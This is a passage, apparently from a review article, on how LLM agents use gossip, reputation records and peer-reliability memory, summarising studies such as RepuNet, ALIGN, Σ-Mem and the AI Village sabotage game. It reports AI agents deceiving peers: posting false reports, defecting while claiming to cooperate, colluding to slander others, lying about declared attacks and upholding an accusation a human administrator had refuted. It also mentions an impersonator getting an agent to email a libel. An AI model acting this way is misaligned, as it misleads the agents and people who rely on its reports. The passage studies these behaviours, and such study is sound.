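| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, so nearly all the benefit came from opinions that agents formed through their own dealings. Gossip would probably matter more in a larger group, where agents rarely meet the same peer twice. The agents in the bottom row did not keep cooperating, even though they still had an ordinary memory of past events. Writing down an explicit judgement of each peer therefore seems to have helped sustain cooperation in a way that storing the events did not.

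It is less clear why the agents cooperated. The prompts for writing a reputation asked the agent to consider trustworthiness, competence and willingness to help others, and to judge itself by the same standards. This may have worked as a regular reminder to be nice. In the prisoner's dilemma, even if the altruistic agents cooperated every time, the self-interested ones must have cooperated about 86% of the time for the average to reach 93%, assuming both groups played equally often. They may have been protecting their reputations or responding to the reminder. Ren and colleagues could have tested this by shuffling the reputations among the agents, which would have kept the reminder but made the information about peers useless.

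Surprisingly, about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, according to a program that classifies the tone of text. The agents that others talked about most also had the best reputations. A group that mainly passes on praise will be slow to warn its members about a cheat. However, a voluntary energy programme gives agents little to complain about, and GPT-4o mini is an older chat model that tends to be agreeable, so other groups may gossip differently.

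### Gossip among agents that never meet again

Gossip is more likely to matter when no agent can punish or reward a partner directly. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game for nine agents. In each of 36 rounds, the program paired two agents that had not met before and made one the donor. The donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5, or do nothing. Agents alternated between the two roles. Only the recipient saw what the donor did. Under the researchers' gossip system, ALIGN, the recipient then posted a message about the donor to the whole group, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

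The prompt told the agents that the game would go on indefinitely and that each round counted for slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ of 0.99. Suppose all agents help partners with a clean record and refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for defecting. A donor that cooperates pays 1 now, gets 5 in its next turn as recipient, pays 1 again after that, and so on. Its expected total is

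(5γ − 1) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that defects avoids losing 1 point now but gets nothing from anybody afterwards, so its total is 0. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least 1/5. Without gossip, later partners would never learn of the defection, so a self-interested donor should always defect. It should also always defect if the agents know when the game will end.

Zhu and colleagues' proof shows a weak point in this calculation. A recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it posts, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. If all the agents ignore the messages, or all the recipients post false ones, the best choice is again to defect.

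Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs for each model and condition. As well as written gossip, they tried messages consisting of a single 0 or 1, with and without telling the agents that 1 meant approval. In another version, donors could post their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's message. Cooperation rates were:

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Written gossip and donors' accounts |
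|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |

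Written gossip of up to 150 words increased cooperation in every model, and the average over the eight rose from 5.5% to 86%. With single-digit signals that had an agreed meaning, the average was 77%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such signals can't fully replace written messages, but the evidence for this is weak. Four models cooperated less with the signals than with written gossip, by 13 to 33 percentage points, but none of these differences is much larger than its standard error. The other four cooperated at least as much with the signals.

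A shared understanding of the signals made a much bigger difference. Without one, average cooperation fell to 43%. Donors still knew that the recipient would post something about them, so knowing they are being watched isn't enough to make most of these models cooperate. One o4-mini donor said it defected because nobody had agreed what the signals meant, so it couldn't rely on a good one to bring later help.

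Some models also responded to how much the future mattered. The reasoning version of DeepSeek never cooperated when γ was 0.1, cooperated 80% of the time at 0.5 and always cooperated at 0.99, which fits the threshold of 1/5. GPT-4o mini always cooperated at 0.1, even though defecting would have earned it more, so its high cooperation is poor evidence that it responds to reputations.

In the runs where every agent cooperated, none acquired a bad record, so gossip worked only as a deterrent. To see how agents treat a peer with a bad record, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that always defected and never posted. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In the donation game, the reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while the chat models mostly posted neutral comments about them. This may partly explain why the agents in RepuNet, which ran on a chat model,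 rarely complained.

Agents in ALIGN also wrote reflections and kept them in memory. When Zhu and colleagues removed the reflections, Kimi and Qwen stopped cooperating altogether. Cooperation hardly changed for o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and the two DeepSeek versions, and it rose from 60% to 98% for Gemini. Most of the models could apparently work out what to do from the public messages alone.

The researchers got similar results in a more realistic market with six sellers and six buyers, where buyers posted reviews. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o mini, buyers and sellers together earned about the same with reviews as without them.

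### What happens when the gossip is false

The agents in ALIGN sometimes posted false reports without being instructed to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. A Qwen agent announced that a donor named Jack had defected, although he had cooperated, and advised the others to refuse him until he changed his behaviour. A false warning like this stays in the public log for the rest of the game. Most models still cooperated at high rates despite such messages, though Gemini and Qwen cooperated least under written gossip.

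Letting donors post their own accounts did more damage. Compared with ordinary written gossip, cooperation fell from 94% to 15% in Llama, from 73% to 22% in Kimi and from 69% to zero in Qwen. Most models still cooperated more than they did without any gossip, as Zhu and colleagues stress. Only 15% of the Llama donors' accounts were truthful. One Qwen donor reasoned that if it defected and claimed to have cooperated, later agents might be unsure which of the two reports to believe. A second source with a strong interest in the answer can thus make a group less informed.

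Zhu and colleagues also introduced two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more points on average than the colluders. This comparison doesn't show how much harm the false accusations did, because the ordinary agents could have outscored the colluders and still lost many points by refusing to help one another.

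Agents in this game struggle to check an accusation because each pair meets only once. If Jack has already been an agent's donor, that agent can compare the accusation with what Jack did then. Otherwise, it can rely only on the other messages. Jack knows that the accusation is false and can stop trusting the accuser, but no other agent has that evidence.

In RepuNet, agents judge gossip by the gossiper's reputation. This helps when a liar already has a bad reputation, but it can backfire when the victim of the lie has one. If agent C believes a false story about agent B, C will also give less weight to B's later reports, including an accurate warning about the agent that started the story.

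### A public record of kept declarations

A system can record whether agents do what they announce and show the result to everyone who deals with them, instead of relying on gossip. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a record in a game where 20 GPT-5 mini agents, each with about five neighbours, built up industry and military force for up to 40 turns. An agent could attack a weaker neighbour and seize its industry. Polluting industry and any military force beyond an agent's green capacity used up a shared biosphere, and everybody lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere.

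On each turn, an agent could declare whom it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. In some runs, it also saw a summary of how well each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. Bhandary and colleagues combined this with a second variation, in which the prompt either did or did not say that lying was allowed:

| Prompt allowed lying | Agents saw the record | Biosphere left at the end | Agents surviving |
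|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

The record increased the share of the biosphere left by about 15 percentage points in both cases, and reduced the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 13% to zero. More agents survived, but fewer than half did even in the best condition.

Showing the record hardly changed how honest the agents were or how much they fought, so neither is likely to explain these gains. Agents' actions contradicted 44% of their declarations when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it allowed lying. Showing the record left the overall rate about the same, though it reduced backstabbing, which here means promising peace and then attacking. Backstabbing never made up more than about 2% of declarations. Most of the lies were empty threats or attacks on a different target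 from the one announced.

The record may have helped agents interpret their neighbours' declarations. An agent that knows its neighbour often makes empty threats has less reason to build up forces in response, and smaller forces would do less damage to the biosphere. Bhandary and colleagues did not test this explanation. The mere mention of truthfulness in the prompt may also have made agents more cautious. A run with the records shuffled among neighbours would show whether it did.

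A summary of this kind also leaves out which lies an agent told. An empty threat counts against an agent as much as a broken promise of peace, although only the broken promise ends in an attack on a neighbour that expected none. The same problem arose in the diner's dilemma, where the Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements by being more helpful than they had said. A record that counted broken promises of peace separately would better show an agent whom to fear.

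### When gossip protects a group and when it spreads a mistake

Gossip protects a group best when members seldom meet the same peer twice, defectors expect bad reports to harm them, and most reports are honest. This protection can fail suddenly when too many reports are dishonest. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents chose a peer, used its services and rated it in a shared pool. Some agents slandered honest peers by giving them the lowest possible rating. While the slanderers were in the minority, the system almost never flagged an honest agent as bad. As they approached half the group, it began to flag nearly all honest agents.

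An invented example shows why there is so little warning. Suppose a system averages ratings between 0 and 1 and flags any agent that scores below 0.5. Honest raters give a good peer 1, and slanderers give it 0. If 40% of the raters are slanderers, the peer scores 0.6 and is not flagged. At 51%, it scores 0.49 and is flagged, along with every other honest agent in the group. A test with two slanderers in a larger group, like Zhu and colleagues' test of collusion, is therefore weak evidence of how the same system would perform with five.

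The simulation also showed that a group needs to keep dealing with peers it suspects. The group caught liars almost perfectly when agents chose peers at random or merely favoured those with better ratings, because low-rated peers still got some requests and therefore new ratings. If one false report leads everybody to avoid a peer at once, nobody will collect the evidence that could clear it, which is the group version of the hot stove effect.

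An honest mistake can do as much harm as slander if agents lose track of where a report came from. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that B is a cheat, and that an honest witness would accuse a cheat 80% of the time and an innocent peer 10% of the time. One accusation should raise its suspicion to 47%, and accusations from three independent witnesses should raise it to 98%. But if two of the three are only repeating the first, its suspicion should stay at 47%. An agent can tell these cases apart if it stores who saw what, but not if it stores only "three peers say B cheats".

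Groups also have to choose between private and public opinions, and both have drawbacks. When agents keep separate records and make occasional errors, they come to disagree about the same peer. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites theoretical work by Hilbe and colleagues, who found that some well-known rules for rewarding good reputations become unstable under these conditions. For example, if A wrongly believes that B is a cheat, A will refuse to help B. C, which knows that B is honest, may then conclude that A is selfish and refuse to help A, so one error damages both reputations even though no agent has lied.

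A public log like the one in ALIGN prevents this by giving all the agents the same reports. But it also delivers a false report to all of them at once. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar case, in which someone posing as an agent's owner got the agent to email a libel to its entire mailing list.

Public logs also grow quickly. Every agent in ALIGN read the full history, which would be impractical in a large population, so Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about an agent's current partner. But this would leave out the messages about the witnesses. An agent deciding whether to help Jack would then see the accusation against him without seeing that his accuser had made false accusations before.

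## Remembering which colleagues give good answers

Agents that share a goal have less reason to suspect one another of cheating, but their answers can still be wrong. Suppose an agent asks three colleagues for the date of a treaty and gets three different dates. If it can't see the source documents, it needs to know which colleague is usually right about dates, because reading the answers more carefully won't help it choose.

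After 50 questions, the agent's log of past conversations would contain 150 answers from its colleagues without showing which were correct. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, distinguish this content memory, which records what agents said and did, from reliability memory, which records who was right and on what kind of task. Counting how often the colleagues agree isn't a safe substitute for reliability memory because, as Feng and colleagues point out, peers can share the same errors.

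An agent with patchy knowledge can sometimes work out which colleague was right by answering the old questions itself and comparing answers. In a hypothetical case, colleague A is always right, colleague B is always wrong, and the agent alone would answer 60% of ten-option questions correctly. Over five past questions, the agent's answers would match A's three times on average and B's about 0.2 times, if its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options. That difference is enough to favour A on a sixth question that the agent can't answer. But if the agent runs on the same model as B, it may make the same mistakes as B and favour B instead.

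### Histories without an answer key

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a history of their peers' answers. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, a maths or coding question along with two peers' answers to it. The prompt also included the same peers' answers to five earlier questions, without an answer key. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, on both the earlier questions and the new one, so a model that identified the correct peer could score 100% by copying its answers.

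The untrained models came nowhere near that. The table gives their accuracy when they also saw the peers' reasoning on the new question:

| Model and questions | Alone | With peers, one step | With peers, two steps | One step, trained | One step, trained, peers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 51.4% | 56.7% | 67.6% | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama, maths | 51.4% | 48.7% | 59.4% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
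| Qwen, coding | 66.2% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Llama, coding | 23.0% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 83.8% | 85.1% |

The paper is named after the two-step version. The model first reads only the history and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. The program then removes the history and shows the model its summary, the new question and the new answers. The model therefore has to judge the peers before it sees how convincing their latest answers look. The method helped in every row of the table without any training.

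Training the one-step models to give correct answers raised their scores further, but it taught them little about using the history. The last column covers tests in which the peer that had always been right gave a wrong answer and the other peer gave the right one. A model that trusted the peer with the good record should have done badly, yet accuracy hardly changed, so the trained models were mostly judging the reasoning in the current answers. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 37 maths and 74 coding questions, so a five-point drop in maths could be a difference of two questions.

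Zhou and colleagues then trained the two-step version with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer at the end of the first step. Qwen reached 100% accuracy in both maths and coding when it could see the peers' reasoning, and 81.1% in maths and 89.2% in coding when it saw only their answers. Adding the same reward to one-step training lowered Qwen's answers-only accuracy in maths from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers instead of the old ones.

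Larger models could do this without training. In a harder test, one peer was always right and three others argued persuasively for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer 92.5% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When it saw only the peers' answers, its accuracy was 97.5% with the two-step method and 87.5% without any history. Qwen 3-8B identified the reliable peer on only 40% of the GPQA questions, where guessing would give 25%, but on 86.7% of the easier MMLU-Pro questions. One would expect this if a model has to judge the old answers itself, since it can't judge answers to questions that are too hard for it.

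Most real colleagues are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the peers were four different models giving their honest answers, the method usually helped, but by less, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. In the answers-only setting on GPQA, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% when it had to name the best peer, but that is a difference of two questions out of 40.

### Recording who is right about what

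Σ-Mem uses an answer key and keeps a numerical record. To avoid lumping different subjects together, the program weights each past result by how similar that question is to the new one. It represents each question as a vector φ of length 1. For each peer it keeps a matrix M, which starts at zero. After the peer answers, an outside check gives a mark c, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the program updates the matrix:

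M ← γM + η c φφᵀ

Here γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, and η sets the size of each update. When a new question ψ arrives, the peer's score is ψᵀMψ. Multiplying this out gives a weighted tally of the peer's past marks:

score = η × sum over past questions of γ^(age) × c × (similarity to the new question)²

The age of a mark is the number of updates since the program recorded it, and similarity is the cosine between the two question vectors. If we ignore forgetting and set η to 1, a right answer to a question with similarity 0.9 adds 0.81 to the score, while a wrong answer to a question with similarity 0.2 subtracts 0.04. No single answer can change the score by more than η.

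A second matrix records whether each pair of peers tends to be right and wrong on the same questions. For each question, the program subtracts the group's average mark from each peer's mark and multiplies the results for each pair. If A and B are right and C is wrong, the differences are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, so the pair A and B gets +0.44, and A and C get −0.89. A and B would also get +0.44 if they were both wrong and C was right. When the program rates A's current answer as right, a positive entry raises its confidence in B's. If all the peers fail together, every difference is zero and the matrix does not record the failure.

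In the experiments, a central model chose among the answers of three small models, one strong in maths, one in answering questions from retrieved text and one in coding. The program could use its scores in several ways. It could send a question to the peer with the highest score before anyone had answered, weight the peers' votes, or alter the central model's internal activity while that model judged each answer. The table gives accuracy on 17,403 questions from six benchmarks outside the training subjects, with ranges covering five central models:

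| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random peer | 54.9% |
| Best single peer overall | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
| Central model without memory | 56.0–60.0% |
| Central model with Σ-Mem | 59.9–61.3% |
| Peer with the highest score | 60.7% |
| Vote weighted by scores | 60.9–61.0% |
| Best peer for each benchmark, known in advance | 60.8% |

The gain over a majority vote is about two points at most. Choosing the peer with the highest score did about as well as knowing in advance which peer was best at each benchmark. With the two central models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, this method did worse than the majority vote on five of the six benchmarks. It did better overall because of BBH, a set of reasoning problems on which one peer was right 28.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% and 12.8% for the others. A record of who is good at what seems to help mainly when one colleague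 is much better than the rest at a recognisable kind of task.

When colleagues specialise, it helps to remember more than one overall score for each. On 2,685 mixed questions in maths, retrieval and coding, a version of Jøsang and Ismail's reputation score that kept one running estimate per peer picked a right answer 51.4% of the time. Choosing by Σ-Mem's scores raised this to between 64.6% and 77.4%. Neither method looked at the peers' answers before choosing.

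### Unable or unwilling

Marks for right and wrong answers don't show whether a colleague who failed was unable to help or didn't try. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents distinguish the two. After each interaction, an agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and writes down evidence for each rating. Four traits concern warmth, such as honesty and working towards the shared goal, and four concern competence, such as carrying out chosen actions successfully. The program adds the latest ratings to the agent's prompt. In the earlier terms for stored beliefs, these are trait labels that keep a summary of their evidence.

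Abdurahman and colleagues first tested this in two 50-round games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, against scripted partners who varied in how often they cooperated and how often their actions succeeded. In the stag hunt, both players get 5 points if they hunt a stag together, a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare always gets 2. The ratings reduced how far Qwen3-8B fell short of the best possible payoff, from 65% to 15% in the stag hunt and from 135% to 78% in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison agents saw the same past rounds and reasoned about them, but wrote no ratings.

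Saved ratings were also useful in later games. An agent rated a partner over 25 rounds, then started a new game against a partner with the same traits, relying only on those ratings, which were now fixed. It recognised the partner's traits about as well as an agent that kept updating its ratings, and it chose better in the early rounds. Ratings from the stag hunt also worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. But agents that carried ratings from the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt judged competence slightly worse than agents with no ratings (0.79 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect).

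The benefit depended on what the ratings contained. In a nine-player game of Werewolf, GPT-4o mini agents had a task score of 25.3 without ratings, 29.5 with ratings they wrote themselves and 36.5 with ratings written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o mini tended to rate everybody favourably, so its ratings gave the agents little information to act on. The acting model was the same each time, so this comparison is close to a test in which only the ratings are swapped.

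Better coordination didn't always produce better work. In one coding set-up, ratings raised the Qwen agents' coordination score from 74.3 to 86.5 and doubled the amount of text they processed, but their task score fell from 57.4 to 56.8.

### A saved record of whom to consult

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, studied each step from a saved record to a final answer. Six agents running on the same model answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question has two passages of evidence. Two agents each received one of these passages, and the other four each received an irrelevant passage. The agents didn't know who had what. The same two agents held the evidence for all 80 questions.

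Every agent first answered from its own passage. Then, in each of three rounds, the program picked a peer for each agent, showed the agent that peer's latest answer and asked it to revise its own. The program could also pick the agent itself, and the agent then saw its own answer again. Agents exchanged only their short answers, usually three or four words long, without the reasoning or the passage behind them.

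The program picked peers with LinUCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward it predicts. For each agent and possible peer, it computes

score = θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), with θ = A⁻¹b

and picks the peer with the highest score. Here x is a list of nine numbers about the choice, including how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own and how well consulting this peer has worked before. The first term is the predicted reward. The second is the bonus, which shrinks as the program gathers evidence about similar choices, and α, its weight, was 1. The matrix A starts as the identity matrix and the vector b at zero. After a choice earns reward r, the program adds xxᵀ to A and rx to b. PeerMem, the system under test, saves A and b, along with each pair's number of consultations and average reward, so that the program can use them again when the same agents return.

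In the simplest case, where x is just the number 1, the predicted reward after n consultations with average reward m is nm/(n + 1), and the bonus is 1/√(n + 1). A peer consulted 24 times with an average reward of 0.3 scores 0.29 + 0.20 = 0.49. A peer nobody has consulted scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the program tries it next. The bonus makes the hot stove effect less likely.

An evaluator with the answer key calculated the reward after each revision:

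r = ½[(s_after − s_before) + s_after]

The score s, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the agent's answer match those of the correct answer. The formula rewards both improving an answer and keeping a good one.

The program learned from the first 40 questions. For the other 40, Chu and colleagues compared a cold start with empty records, a warm start with the saved records, and a shuffled start in which they attached the saved records to the wrong peers. The program kept learning in all three. They made 12 paired runs for each of two models, with these results for warm starts compared with cold ones (95% intervals in brackets):

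| Measure | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations of other evidence holders, as a share of all choices | +4.9 points (0.8 to 9.0) | +4.1 points (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Shortfall from the best peer in hindsight | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Final answer score, out of 100 | −1.26 (−3.15 to +0.62) | +0.23 (−0.57 to +1.04) |

The saved records changed whom agents consulted but did not detectably improve their final answers. Warm starts didn't clearly beat shuffled ones in final score either. The shuffle was only partial, because about a third of the records about evidence holders stayed with an evidence holder.

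### Where the benefit is lost

Some of the benefit disappeared at the first step, because agents with a cold start soon learned whom to ask. Consultation counts show that Qwen agents chose other evidence holders 46% of the time after a cold start and 51% after a warm one, compared with 28% expected from random choice. The bonus also kept the program trying everyone, so even after a warm start its choices were about as varied as if it had picked evenly among 4.7 of the six agents.

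The next loss came when agents read the answers. Evidence holders have only one of the two relevant passages, and their first answers scored about 52 out of 100 with Qwen and 37 with Gemma. The share of readings that offered a better answer than the reader's own rose from 18.7% to 20.9% with Qwen and didn't rise with Gemma. In the Qwen runs, nearly half of the extra consultations of evidence holders came from the other evidence holder, which needed help less.

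Agents made uneven use of the answers they read. When a Qwen agent and its peer disagreed, the agent switched to the peer's answer 27.4% of the time after a cold start and 25.6% after a warm one. Some of those switches were mistakes. One agent had correctly answered "Mumbai" but changed its answer to "Unknown" after reading that answer from a peer with an irrelevant passage. On average, Qwen agents without evidence gained 5 to 6 points from reading the answer of an agent with evidence, while agents with evidence lost about 2 points from reading the answer of an agent without it.

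These figures give a rough idea of how much the warm start could have helped. With Qwen, readers gained about 5 points more from consulting an evidence holder than from consulting another agent. The warm start led them to do so in 4.9% more choices, and there were three choices per question, so the expected gain is about 0.05 × 3 × 5, or 0.7 points, even if no later round undid it. The interval for the final score is nearly four points wide, so an experiment of this size would probably miss such a gain, although Qwen's estimate was negative. The comparison of readings is also observational, since the program chose who read what.

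Even choosing peers well helped only a little in this task. Choosing peers at random gave final scores of 31.6 with Qwen and 13.8 with Gemma, 3.2 and 1.1 points below a cold start. Knowing whom to ask might help agents more if they could also see a peer's passage or reasoning.

### When a good record goes out of date

A record of which peers were right can mislead a model when a previously reliable peer gives a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues repeated their reversal test with the two-step method, in which models rely much more on the history. When the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in the answers-only condition on GPQA fell from 97.5% to 35.0%. It scored 90% without any peers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell less, from 85.0% to 75.0%, so it seems to have relied more on its own judgement.

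One partial remedy is to have the model work out its own answer separately and consider that reasoning when it weighs the peers' answers. In a related test where every peer was wrong, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 35% to 55%, still below the 72.5% it scored with no history and no separate reasoning.

These tests changed the peer on a single question, so the model had no chance to adjust. Abdurahman and colleagues switched a partner's traits halfway through a 50-round game. Agents with trait ratings often kept proposing cooperation for several rounds after a cooperative partner turned uncooperative. In the stag hunt, they recognised the partner's new level of competence less well than agents without ratings (0.59 against 0.71). In the prisoner's dilemma, they still did better than agents without ratings, who had trouble even before the switch. Agents were prompted to focus on dominant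 patterns rather than isolated events, which helps with noisy partners but slows the response to real change.

Σ-Mem's forgetting factor, γ, involves the same trade-off. For a peer whose average mark on a kind of question is μ, the signal-to-noise ratio of its record settles at μ√((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly triples this ratio, but an old mark then takes 69 updates to lose half its weight, instead of about seven.

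Feng and colleagues tested the record on a different pattern of reliability by swapping answers between peers while keeping their names. They swapped answers only on questions where the usual best peer was right and another was wrong. With 90% of these questions swapped, Qwen3-0.6B without memory still chose its favourite peer 1,830 times out of 2,685 and was right 46.2% of the time. With Σ-Mem, it chose that peer only 81 times and was right 71.1% of the time. The simple reputation score did even better, at 75.2%, because one peer was now best overall.

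With half of the questions swapped, Σ-Mem made four of the five central models 1.9 to 3.9 points worse than they were without memory. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory faithfully reflected an ambiguous history. But always choosing the coding model would have been right 62.9% of the time, compared with 56% to 58% for choosing by Σ-Mem's scores, so the history did contain useful information. Mixed evidence should also have less influence on the decision, but here it overrode better judgements.

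Chu and colleagues tested the effect of outdated records by moving the evidence. In a new set of 12 runs with Qwen3.5-9B, the program first learned from 40 questions. For the remaining 40, the two evidence holders traded passages with two other agents in half of the conditions. The main measure was the effect of a warm start when the evidence had moved minus its effect when it had not, which came to −1.38 points (interval −3.50 to +0.73). Outdated records may therefore have lowered scores by several points, made no difference, or helped slightly.

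After the move, the effect of a warm start was −1.50 points (interval −2.79 to −0.20). This apparent harm could be due to chance, because it was one of many secondary comparisons and Chu and colleagues didn't adjust for their number. It also isn't evidence that agents lost points by going back to the former evidence holders, because warm-start agents chose them about as often after the move as cold-start agents did (difference −1.1 points, interval −4.0 to +1.8). The two groups differed more clearly in how often the program gave agents their own previous answers, which was 5.0 points more often for warm-start agents.

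One possible reason is that moving the evidence also changed what each agent knew. An agent that had previously held the evidence had a saved record of doing well by keeping its own answer, but it now based that answer on an irrelevant passage. If this is the reason, the agent's outdated trust was partly trust in itself. To separate trust in itself from trust in its peers, an experiment would have to move the evidence among the peers without changing the agent's own passage.

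### Finding out who was right

These systems all depend on some kind of feedback about what was correct or successful. PeerMem's program received a score based on the correct answer after every revision. Σ-Mem needs a mark for every peer on every question, including peers whose answers nobody used. That protects it from the hot stove effect, but every peer has to answer and something has to check every answer. Accuracy rose as Feng and colleagues increased the share of questions with feedback from 5% to 100%.

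The other two methods need less. Trait ratings rely on visible outcomes such as payoffs and error messages, and they seem to be better when those outcomes are clear. GPT-4o mini's ratings were generic in most settings but about as informative as Qwen's in coding, where a program either runs or fails. Epistemic Context Learning doesn't give the model the correct answers during use, but its training rewards were based on known answers, and a model without that training has to know enough to judge the past answers itself.

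Many real tasks provide no such check. Nobody may ever establish whether a strategy memo gave the best advice, and a five-year forecast can't be scored for five years. If a team scores its members against the majority answer instead, the most accurate member can end up with the worst record. Suppose A and B run on the same model, always give the same answer to yes-or-no questions and are right 60% of the time, while C is right 90% of the time and errs independently. A and B always form the majority, so their recorded accuracy is 100%. C agrees with them 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so its recorded accuracy is only 58%.

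A team could instead mix in questions whose answers it already knows. The resulting record would be reliable evidence of how well each colleague answers similar questions, but much weaker evidence for harder questions that nobody can check, where an agent most needs to know whom to believe.

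## False suspicion and ignored warnings in long-running groups

Agents that work together for days rarely have known correct answers to judge each other's work against, so they rely on their notes, messages from peers and what they can see of that work. An agent may come to distrust a peer that has done nothing wrong. It may also make the opposite mistake of recognising a real danger and warning others without changing its own behaviour.

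Most of the evidence consists of single incidents from 2026 with no control group. Recordings show what the agents wrote and when, but observers usually inferred why an agent acted as it did.

### A hidden pattern in innocent code

AI Village is a long-running project in which agents based on different models share a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory file. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the memory system in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the shorter version, which goes into its prompt at the start of the next session.

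*Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, the Village's own account by Tekofsky, describes a project in which 12 agents built a role-playing game together while some tried to sabotage it. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for that day. Saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

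GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but the other agents became wary of it after technical problems kept it quiet on the first day. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so convinced of GPT-5's guilt that it searched the white space in one of GPT-5's scripts. According to Kozobarich, DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the irregular indentation into the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG and treated this as a possible hidden signature. The agents voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, and GPT-5 apologised.

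Both pieces of evidence were weak. The agents rolled the die again each day, so GPT-5's silence on day one had no bearing on its role on day two. If the die had six sides, the chance that GPT-5 was a saboteur was 17%. The string was hardly more informative, because a random sequence of 14 Es and Gs contains "EGG" about 90% of the time. Even if a saboteur's code always contained "EGG", finding it should have raised the suspicion only to 18%. DeepSeek also chose how to turn spaces into letters after it had started looking for an egg.

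The unanimous vote may not be strong confirmation, because Tekofsky reports only that the other agents went along with DeepSeek. If they relied on its reading of the code, their votes were not independent judgements. GPT-5's apology was also poor evidence, since chat models may apologise for things they haven't done.

Some suspicion was reasonable in this game. With 12 agents and a six-sided die, there would be two saboteurs a day on average, and a wrongly excluded agent missed only the rest of that day. Several agents also made mistakes that resembled sabotage. One episode in a game about deception isn't enough to conclude that DeepSeek is generally prone to false accusations, although Tekofsky calls its behaviour here paranoid.

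In a second case, the agents voted to exclude Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, a human administrator told them that the failure had been real. They acknowledged this but decided to let the vote stand, and one of them later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". In a later session, that agent would read an accusation of lying that the administrator had already refuted.

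### The loan dispute

By August 2026, each Village agent had its own goal. Claude Opus 4.6 traded on Manifold Markets, a prediction site with its own currency, mana, and had borrowed mana from one of the site's users. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter, and GLM-5.2 looked after the agents' well-being. The agents also kept a numbered list, headed "Pattern 14", of what they took to be manipulation attempts.

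An outside follower of the project, floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, reconstructed the dispute from the recordings. The times are approximate:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 am | Opus 4.6 notes that the loan is due the next day and that it can't easily sell its holdings |
| 1:55 pm | Someone breaks into Opus 4.6's account and sends most of its mana away |
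| 2:24 pm | A user asks, through Opus 4.5, that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message |
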